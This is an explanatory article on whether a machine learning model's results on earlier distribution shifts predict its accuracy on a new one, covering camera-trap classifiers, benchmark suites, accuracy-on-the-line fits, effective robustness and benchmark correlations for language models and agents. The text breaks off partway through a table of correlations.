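# Does a Track Record of Handling Past Distribution Shifts Predict the Next One?

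## What counts as a track record across distribution shifts

The data a machine learning model is used on usually differ from the data it was trained on. For example, the photographs may come from another place, the patients from another hospital, or the sentences from another kind of text. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it often makes the model less accurate. People deciding whether to use a model in a new setting therefore look at how it performed in earlier ones. A model's track record is its results on several earlier shifts, used as evidence about how it will perform on one not yet seen.

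Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes in front of them. They leave hundreds of these running and use image classifiers to identify the animals. Suppose a conservation agency trained a classifier on photographs from a few sites and then used it at three other sites, where it identified about 80% of the animals correctly. The agency now wants to use it at a fourth new site. Nobody has labelled any photographs from there, so the three earlier results are most of the agency's evidence about how well the classifier will work.

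Published results on camera traps give some reason for caution. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained a classifier on images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest and tested it on new images from those locations and from nine others. The classifier misidentified 19.06% of the images from the familiar locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones. Both sets contained the same species in broadly similar proportions, so a different mix of animals probably does not explain the gap.

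Newer models score higher, but their accuracy still varies between sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2 at 546 camera traps without retraining it for any of them. The model's accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps and between 50% and 80% at 162. The paper also tried to forecast accuracy at each trap from the model's confidence, which requires no labels. Confidence and accuracy were moderately correlated, but many traps lay well off the trend. The paper lists predicting success at a new site as an open problem.

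### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is one source or setting of data, such as a hospital, a camera location or a text genre. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, put this formally. Each domain d has its own probability distribution P_d over inputs x and correct answers y. The training data are a mixture of domains, with weight q_d on each:

P_train = Σ q_d^train · P_d

The training and test data are both mixtures of domains, but with different weights. Moving a classifier to a new camera puts all the test weight on a domain that had zero weight in training. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on fresh data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on data from a different source. In the experiment by Beery and her co-authors, ID accuracy was about 81% and OOD accuracy was about 59%.

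Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y changes. That distribution can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and each standard category of shift changes one factor and leaves the other fixed.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a fox should still be classified as a fox.

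In a label shift, the classes change in frequency, but each class looks the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that becomes rarer because of preventive measures, while diagnosed patients show the same clinical picture. A model that has learned the old infection rate will then tend to diagnose the disease too often.

A concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and answer. It can happen because people redraw the categories, as when two classes merge into one, an example given in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). It can also happen because a cue changes its meaning, a case isolated by the artificial dataset Colored MNIST. The task is to sort handwritten digits, each coloured red or blue, into two classes. The link between colour and label has a strength of 0.1 in one domain, 0.2 in another and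 0.9 in the last. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained on two of these domains at a time and tested on the remaining one. Standard training gave 72.7% accuracy on the first domain, 73.2% on the second and only 10.0% on the last, where tossing a coin would give 50%. A model that scores so far below chance has learned a real pattern in its training data that is reversed in the test data. Past results are least reliable under this kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) points out, for tables of data, that when the relation itself changes, the old data may tell one little about the new.

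In a subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. Koh and colleagues describe a model that classifies land use from satellite images and was trained on far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The low accuracy in Africa has little effect on the average over both regions while African images are rare, but it becomes apparent when someone starts using the model mainly in Africa.

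Real shifts seldom fall into one category. A new camera site changes the background, the camera angle and the balance of species all at once. Shifts also occur at a camera that never moves. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's images into intervals of about a month, added up the absolute changes in every species' share from one interval to the next, and averaged the sums. One camera scored 0.12 and another 0.77. Half of each score is the average share of images that would have to change species to turn one interval's mix into the next, which is roughly 6% at the first camera and 39% at the second. A year of use at the second camera therefore exposes a classifier to much more shift than the fixed location suggests.

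### How researchers build a record

The basic procedure is to train on some domains, test on a domain not used for training or for choosing the model, and repeat with another domain held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a standard software suite for this, DomainBed. It covers seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, or four of the camera locations from Beery's collection. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine training methods.

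WILDS, the suite by Koh and colleagues, contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. Its wildlife dataset contains photos of 182 species from 323 cameras. A standard model had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on cameras it was trained on and 31.0 on new ones. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100, balances missed animals against false identifications, and gives rare and common species equal weight. Other datasets contain tumour images from five hospitals, product reviews by thousands of users, and computer code from different repositories.

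Many other track records are based on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used to test image classifiers for over a decade. Its variants keep the categories but change the pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to existing pictures.

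A common text task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains models on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs from ten written and spoken genres. It then tests them on ANLI, which contains statements people wrote to fool a model; ContractNLI, which uses contracts; and WANLI, which the language model GPT-3 generated to imitate difficult patterns in MNLI.

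The choice of test sets matters a great deal. In the same paper, a model was trained on Amazon product reviews for sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It scored 90.9% on further Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, so the shift to film reviews did not lower its score. On DynaSent, a set of deliberately difficult sentences, it scored 47.4%. A track record made up only of datasets like IMDb would have shown no failures, but it would have been nearly worthless because those datasets contained almost nothing new to the model.

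Choosing shifts because they hurt performance distorts the record in the opposite direction just as easily. Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance, and set aside several real shifts that caused none. Yuan and colleagues likewise favoured the test sets on which their model did worst. This is sensible for improving methods, but the average drop across such a suite does not estimate the drop to expect from a shift picked at random, and neither group claims that it does.

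An OOD score also needs a suitable baseline. Suppose a model learns to find ears of wheat in European fields and then does worse in North America. The shift may be the cause, but wheat may also grow more densely in the American fields, which would make the ears harder to pick out for any model, including one trained there. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer, where they have the data, to keep the test images fixed and vary only the training data. On their wheat dataset, a model trained partly on images from the test regions scored 63.3% and a model trained without such images scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity lowered the second model's score by about 14 points. Many records only compare a model's in-distribution and OOD scores, which can't separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test images.

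### Level, rank and residual

A track record might predict three things about the next shift: how well a model will do (level prediction), which of several models will do better (rank prediction), and how far a model's performance will be above or below what its in-distribution (ID) accuracy implies (residual prediction).

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that on many shifts, across many models, OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with ID accuracy after a change of scale. Where this holds, the line gives each model's expected OOD accuracy. The residual is the model's distance above or below the line, which is called its effective robustness.

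The three questions can have different answers on the same data. In the invented figures below, Model A is the agency's classifier, and B and C are rivals. Sites 1 to 3 are the track record, and site 4 is the new location. For simplicity, suppose we know from tests of many other models how many points a model usually loses at each site relative to its ID accuracy.

| | ID accuracy (%) | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 (new) |
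|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 79 | 82 | 56 |
| Model B | 86 | 79 | 77 | 81 | 49 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 67 | 72 | 45 |
| Usual loss (points) | – | 10 | 12 | 8 | 35 |

The record predicts the models' ranking at the fourth site very well but predicts their scores badly. A beat B and B beat C at each of the first three sites, and the order is the same at the fourth, so an agency that only wanted to choose among the three would have chosen correctly. But Model A averaged 80.3% over the first three sites, with hardly any variation, and then scored 56% at the fourth. Its earlier scores were steady because those three sites happened to be about equally hard, so the steadiness was not evidence that the fourth score would be similar.

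The residuals also fail to predict how a model will do at the next site. Model B's expected scores were 76% at site 1, 74% at site 2 and 78% at site 3, and it beat each by exactly three points. Anyone looking for a model that handles new sites unusually well would have picked it. At site 4 its expected score was 51%, and it fell two points short.

The reverse is also possible. If the scores at site 4 had been 78% for A, 80% for B and 71% for C, each would have been within three points of that model's earlier average, but the agency would have picked the wrong model.

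*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews what happened when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. The paper distinguishes two inferences from a test score. A generalization inference extends the score to fresh data drawn in the same way and rests on ordinary sampling theory. An extrapolation inference extends it to other datasets, which requires the further premise that performance is stable across them. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find that premise well supported for rankings but poorly supported for scores.

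Rankings are not always so stable. DomainBed compared nine methods at the four camera locations, including Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the domains with the largest errors. Mixup came first at L43, by less than a point, and at L100, where it scored 60.6% and Group DRO came last with 47.2%. Based on those two locations alone, Mixup would have seemed to have a good track record, but at L46 it came last with 35.2% and Group DRO came first with 43.0%.

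### Whose record it is

The agency's three results all come from one fixed model, as do BioCLIP 2's results at 546 cameras. Most published tables instead combine results from different models trained by the same method. For each location they held out, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained new networks on the other three, so the networks tested at L100 had trained on L46, and vice versa. No single network has an OOD score at all four locations, so the track record belongs to the training method. A user who then follows the usual practice and trains a final model on all four locations will deploy a model with no OOD results of its own, relying on those of other models trained the same way. The practice also assumes that the next location comes from the same population as the old ones, which is close to assuming that the domains are exchangeable and their order carries no information.

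How well a method's track record applies to a single model trained with it depends on the shift. Koh and colleagues repeated each training run several times. On the wildlife dataset, the OOD scores of the repeats had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so one run's score predicts another's fairly well. On the tumour images, the average OOD accuracy was 70.3% and the standard deviation was 6.4 points, so two models trained the same way could easily differ by ten points.

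The record of a model family is an even looser kind of track record. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models, and a line fitted to that many points is good evidence of how models with a given ID accuracy usually perform under shift. But it gives no information about how the particular model someone is about to deploy will differ from that pattern.

Updates raise the same difficulty, though it is easy to miss. Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 at 20 of their cameras, using all the labelled images each camera had gathered so far, and tested it on the following interval. Average accuracy was 75.8% for the original model, 53.2% after this retraining, and 82.2% after retraining with a more careful method. In both cases, the earlier scores belonged to a different model from the retrained one. Similarly, if the agency retrains its classifier after site 3, the results from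 the first three sites come from an earlier version of the model it installs at site 4.

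## Predicting accuracy on a new shift from accuracy on familiar data

Besides its three earlier results, the conservation agency knows its classifier's ID accuracy at the original sites. ID accuracy is easy to measure, and on many shifts it predicts OOD accuracy closely. A track record is therefore useful only so far as it improves on a forecast from ID accuracy alone. It may add little, as in the invented figures for Models A, B and C, where ranking the models by ID accuracy gives the same order they kept at all three earlier sites.

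### Two remade test sets

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same few test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that the winning models were fitted to those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* They collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took the new pictures from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant Flickr uploads from about the same years, and gave the annotators the original instructions.

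Scores fell while the ranking held. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network that came 64th on both test sets, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. In fact, a straight line gave each model's new accuracy quite well (all figures in per cent):

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

The slopes were evidence against overfitting. Each extra point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If years of tuning had merely fitted models to the original test images, later models would have gained less on the new set than on the old. Recht and his co-authors note that this doesn't exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new set by the same amount.

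The size of the drop on ImageNet depended on how the test images were chosen. The researchers had shown crowd workers grids of candidate images and recorded how many workers picked each one as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with a different rule for how often workers had to pick an image. All three contained correctly labelled pictures. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the one with the most frequently picked images. On each set, the models still lay close to a line when their new accuracy was plotted against their original accuracy.

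Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later remeasured how often workers picked the images and corrected for a bias in the matching, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The correction left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they examined unexplained. So a detail of data cleaning can move every model's score by more than ten points while barely changing their ranking. Anyone forecasting the level of accuracy on a new dataset would need to know such details, which people rarely record.

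### The probit scale

A straight line in plain percentages can predict impossible accuracies. For a model with 40% accuracy on the original test set, the CIFAR-10 formula predicts a new accuracy of −5%. Recht and his co-authors therefore also fitted the line on a probit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 98% about 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to the probit, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

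The change of scale improves the fit. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compared the two fits for 66 ImageNet models. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, rose from 0.988 to 0.998, and the largest error fell from 4.4 points to 1.0.

Suppose the line is probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.5 on one shift and probit(OOD) = 0.6 × probit(ID) − 0.8 on another. Two models with ID accuracies of 90% and 95% would then have the following OOD accuracies.

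| | Model with 90% ID accuracy | Model with 95% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probit of ID accuracy | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| OOD probit, slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| OOD accuracy on that shift | 74% | 84% |
| OOD probit, slope 0.6 and intercept −0.8 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| OOD accuracy on that shift | 49% | 57% |

The model that scores higher on familiar data also scores higher on both shifts, by about nine points each time. But it scores 84% on one shift and 57% on the other, and its ID accuracy doesn't indicate which to expect. Any line with a positive slope preserves the models' ranking, but each model's accuracy on the shift depends on the slope and intercept, which nobody knows for a new shift until someone has fitted them.

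Fitting the line takes labelled data from the new domain. If the agency labelled 400 independent photographs from its fourth site, it could test its own classifier on them directly and learn its accuracy to within about five percentage points, so it would hardly need the line. For predicting a model's level of accuracy, the line is therefore mostly useful when other people have already tested other models on the same shift.

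### More than 3,000 models

Remade test sets are unusually mild shifts, since their makers try to avoid any shift at all. Miller and colleagues asked whether the line also appears on larger ones. For each pair of datasets they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on data from the familiar source, varying the architecture, the training method, the amount of data and the random starting point.
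2. Test every model on held-out data from the familiar source and on data from the new one.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other, both on a probit scale.

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and the project took more than 100,000 test runs. The fits below are for the pairs where Miller and his co-authors found a linear trend.

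| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (remade test set) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (another remake) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, ImageNet pictures) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (a separate benchmark) | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
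| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these fits are very tight. The camera-trap rows, which are closest to the agency's problem, have the loosest fits. For models trained from scratch, ID accuracy explains just over half of the variation in accuracy between models at new cameras. A later survey of many more dataset pairs found that the relation varies considerably between pairs.

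Miller and his co-authors also varied one thing at a time: the size of CIFAR-10 models, the settings of the training algorithm, the number of passes through the data (testing after each one), and the amount of training data, using random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. Each change raised or lowered a model's ID accuracy, but the model stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. The pattern recurred on four other shifts, including the fog and the satellite images. So a team that raises its model's ID accuracy by tuning can expect OOD accuracy to rise too, but only as far as the line predicts.

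The paper conjectures that, on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the fitted line predicts the OOD accuracy of any model with standard training on the original data to within one percentage point. If so, choosing the best model for the new data only requires choosing the best one on the familiar data. An earlier OOD result would then add little information beyond ID accuracy.

### Why there might be a line

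Recht and his co-authors offer a small model of how the line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, and a classifier with skill s gets it right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of the probit. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on it has the probit

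(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A second test set gives the same expression with its own mean and standard deviation. Eliminating s from the two leaves a straight line:

probit(new) = u × probit(old) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Here the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the old and new test sets. Both u and v depend only on the two sets of images, not on a classifier's skill. Tuning and longer training change that skill, so they move the classifier along the line without changing the line. Harder images lower the intercept, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens the slope. The authors stress that they offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. For one thing, it assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier.

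Miller and colleagues derive a line from assumptions about the data instead. They consider two classes of points in a space of d dimensions, one centred on μ and the other on −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ separates them. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the class centres some distance β in a random direction Δ. Working out the classifier's accuracy after the shift gives

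probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The last term therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, leaving a line with slope α/γ.

The derivation also suggests when the line should fail. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to hurt some of them more than others. Pretraining data from elsewhere may contain information about Δ and lift a model above the line. The line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds of points as well as their size. Miller and his co-authors tested this last prediction by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The fit had an R² of only 0.44 with noise spread evenly in all directions, compared with 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the pictures. This is good support for a model so much simpler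 than real images, although it doesn't explain why shifts such as fog give such a clean line.

Mania and Sra start from the classifiers' mistakes. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that a weaker one gets right. The 70% model then gets an extra 10% of the images right, and the 80% model another 10%. If the shift makes both of these groups more or less common by the same factor, the 70% model's accuracy stays midway between the other two, and the three points stay on a line.

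Real models meet these conditions approximately. Mania and Sra define the dominance probability of a pair as the chance that the less accurate model classifies an image correctly and the more accurate one does not. Among their 66 ImageNet models, it was always below 9%, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. They also require that, for any three models, each mixed pattern of right and wrong answers be about as common in the new data as in the old. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the frequencies of these patterns fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, plus or minus less than a percentage point. With perfect dominance, a shift of that size can put the 70% model at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two.

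Neither dominance nor a small shift is enough alone. If the three models make their mistakes independently, Mania and Sra can construct a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 after which the models score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The 70% model is then below the 60% model and 16 points off the line. In another example, dominance is perfect but the shift is large, and the models score 50%, 90% and 90%.

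On this account, rankings survive a shift largely because image classifiers make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra say they do not know why the mistakes are similar. The cause could be shared training data, similar architectures or something else. Until the cause is known, it is hard to be confident that the next model, which may be trained in a new way, will fall on the same line as earlier models.

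### Where the line fails

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the hospital left out of training. A developer who knew only a model's accuracy at the familiar hospitals could not tell whether it would work at the new one.

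Chance differences between training runs don't fully explain the spread, since it remained large after the researchers averaged each model over ten runs. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong random alterations to the training images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. Miller and his co-authors suspect that the spread arises partly because images from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so a test set contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. They imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many variants of a small number of test images, and OOD scores became more variable. Results from earlier hospitals can add the most information on shifts like Camelyon17, where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy so poorly.

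Pretraining can also change which line a network falls on. On remade CIFAR-10 test sets and on the satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the camera traps they fell on a different line, and its position also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 with no further training formed another line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. So before the agency uses a line fitted to other camera-trap models, it has to know that those models had a similar training history to its own.

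The linear trend also appears in adversarial robustness, which is a model's accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models built to resist such attacks and found that on many shifts, their robustness on new data rose linearly with their robustness on familiar data. Some models departed far from the trend, so a strong correlation across hundreds of models can still leave large errors in predictions for an individual one. One model lost 46 points of robustness when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and its overall rank fell from 22nd on familiar data to 57th under shift. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it was unusually robust to types of attack not used in its training.

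The line may even slope downwards, as it would in Colored MNIST among models that differ only in how heavily they rely on colour. Selecting for high ID accuracy would then favour models that do worse on the new shift.

### What counts as familiar for a language model

All the studies so far begin with a training set and fresh data from the same source. Current language models have no such reference point. Their developers train them on text from a large part of the web, usually without publishing exactly which text, and then train them further on many tasks. As a result, nobody outside the developer can say with confidence whether a given test is in-distribution.

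Training data still matter for language models. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and researchers have found regular relations between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determined these relations, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect. This closely resembles the result for image classifiers, where tuning moved a model along its line and pretraining on different data sometimes moved it to a new one. The finding helps little when comparing commercial models whose training data are secret.

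The closest substitute for ID accuracy is a model's overall performance across benchmarks. Researchers put scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If this sum accounts for most of the variation, they call it a general ability factor, by analogy with the factor psychologists extract from human intelligence tests.

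Several groups found such a factor in 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) the share was almost 70%, although as many as three factors passed the usual test for being more than noise. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The leading component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

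Zhu also tested how well a model's average score across benchmarks predicts its score on a benchmark left out of that average. Zhu did this for each of the four benchmarks, out of twelve, that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The average on the other eleven explained 77% of the variance in scores, while release date and model scale alone explained 46%. Using three factors instead of one average raised the 77% to 81%, but this small gain disappeared with a different type of statistical model.

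The 77% is impressive, but Zhu's set-up was more favourable than the agency's. Zhu needed other models' scores on the left-out benchmark to translate a general average into a score on it. The line for image classifiers has the same limit. A general index can place a new model among models that have already taken a test, but if no model has taken the test, it gives only the models' likely order, not their scores.

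The factor partly reflects the passage of time, since release date accounts for about half of its variation in Zhu's data. After Zhu removed the trend with date, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 in *benchmark correlations* and warns of the same effect. When a benchmark's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. The order of models released within a year of each other may differ much more between tests.

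Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models specialised for reasoning appeared. The later figure rests on four models, far too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's much larger and more recent sample still has a dominant factor. Within each period, however, Krakauer compares models released at roughly the same time, as a buyer choosing among current models must. Correlations across many years of models are probably too optimistic for that buyer.

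Differences in familiarity may cause some of the disagreement between benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings often differ between tests of closely related skills. When the researchers first trained every model on the type of task being tested, the rankings became much more alike. This suggests that benchmarks partly measure how much practice a model has already had with that kind of question. Those differences in practice still matter to a user who plans to deploy a model without such training.

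### Agents

A model's general standing predicts its performance less well when it has to act as an agent. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as running code, searching or calling other programs. Exgentic (Bandel and colleagues, 2026) compares five agent architectures and five underlying models on six benchmarks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that the study connected the agents to each benchmark through a common interface, without customising them for individual tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

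That range is very wide. If scores followed normal distributions, two randomly chosen agents would keep their order from one benchmark to another about 83% of the time at a correlation of 0.85, but only about 61% of the time at 0.32, compared with 50% by chance. How well an agent's lead on one benchmark predicts a lead on another therefore depends heavily on which two benchmarks are compared.

Patel and colleagues take such results as evidence that rankings do not transfer to new settings. They mistakenly cite the ImageNet remake in support, although model ranks barely changed there. Their own example is a competition with 149 teams, in which organisers scored agents on public tasks and again on hidden ones. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 entries in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 entries in the execution track. With so few entries, the execution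 figure is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. The planning result is firmer, and the public ranking in that track carried over to the hidden tasks to a fair degree.

Similar tasks seem to give more similar rankings. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.67 with a general test of reasoning about images, 0.59 with a test of graduate-level science and 0.44 with a test of reading charts. But the ranking of twelve models on its spatial-planning questions correlated at 0.895 with their ranking on an interactive benchmark of physical tasks. If this holds more widely, someone choosing an agent would learn more from one closely matched test than from a high average over many unrelated ones.

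General ability also complicates the study of track records. Models that do well on one unfamiliar dataset may tend to do well on another because they have learned something about coping with shifts, or just because they are better models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) separates these explanations for language models fine-tuned on a particular dataset, using performance on that dataset as the familiar baseline. It removes the part of each out-of-distribution score that in-domain performance predicts, then correlates what is left across datasets. Only a correlation that remains after this step is evidence that success on one shift predicts success on another beyond what in-domain accuracy already implies.

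## Whether handling one shift predicts handling another

General ability alone can produce a run of good results. The agency's three earlier good results therefore improve on a prediction from ID accuracy only if models that beat their expected accuracy on one shift also tend to beat it on the next.

### Effective robustness

The usual measure of how far a model beats its expected accuracy comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They give the example of one classifier that scores 80% on familiar data and 75% after a shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, they work out the OOD accuracy β(x) that is normal for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its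 distance from that norm:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

For most of their shifts, they fit β as a straight line through 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet and without any special robustness technique. The fit uses a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the accuracy range much as the probit scale does.

The most accurate model they tested was EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a network trained with 300 million extra images. It scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard model at that level would lose about 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, and this one lost about 7.5:

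acc_OOD = 88.3 − 7.5 = 80.8

β(88.3) = 88.3 − 8.6 = 79.7

ρ = 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1

Nearly all of this model's lead on ImageNet-V2 is therefore what its ImageNet accuracy predicts, and about one point is left over.

A model with a large residual can still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, that had been hardened against adversarial attacks. On a test built from video frames, the hardened versions had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. Hardening had lowered their ID accuracy so much that their mediocre OOD accuracy was still higher than expected.

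The residual also depends on the trend line it is measured from. ImageNet-A consists of images that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would fit both groups poorly, so the researchers fitted two.

### Partial correlation

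With residuals in hand, one can ask whether they persist. Write e₁ for the models' residuals on one shift and e₂ for their residuals on another. The correlation between e₁ and e₂ across models is the partial correlation of the two OOD scores, controlling for ID accuracy. If both norms are straight lines fitted to the same models, it equals

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where r₁₂ is the plain correlation between the two OOD scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9. If the OOD scores correlate at 0.81, the partial correlation is zero, so the impressive 0.81 comes entirely from ID accuracy. If they correlate at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.47.

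For the invented Models A, B and C, scores at site 1 and site 4 correlate at 0.83, but residuals correlate at −0.94. The residuals were 0, +3 and 0 at site 1 and +1, −2 and 0 at site 4. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the two correlations can differ in the same way in a much larger set.

### Synthetic and natural shifts on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. They asked whether robustness to synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures, predicts robustness to natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures from other sources. Many researchers had assumed it does, since synthetic shifts are much easier to produce.

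They computed each model's effective robustness on every shift. They then left out the standard models, which lie near the line by construction, and correlated the residuals of the rest. The table gives the results for two synthetic measures: accuracy averaged over many image corruptions and accuracy averaged over several adversarial attacks.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
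|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
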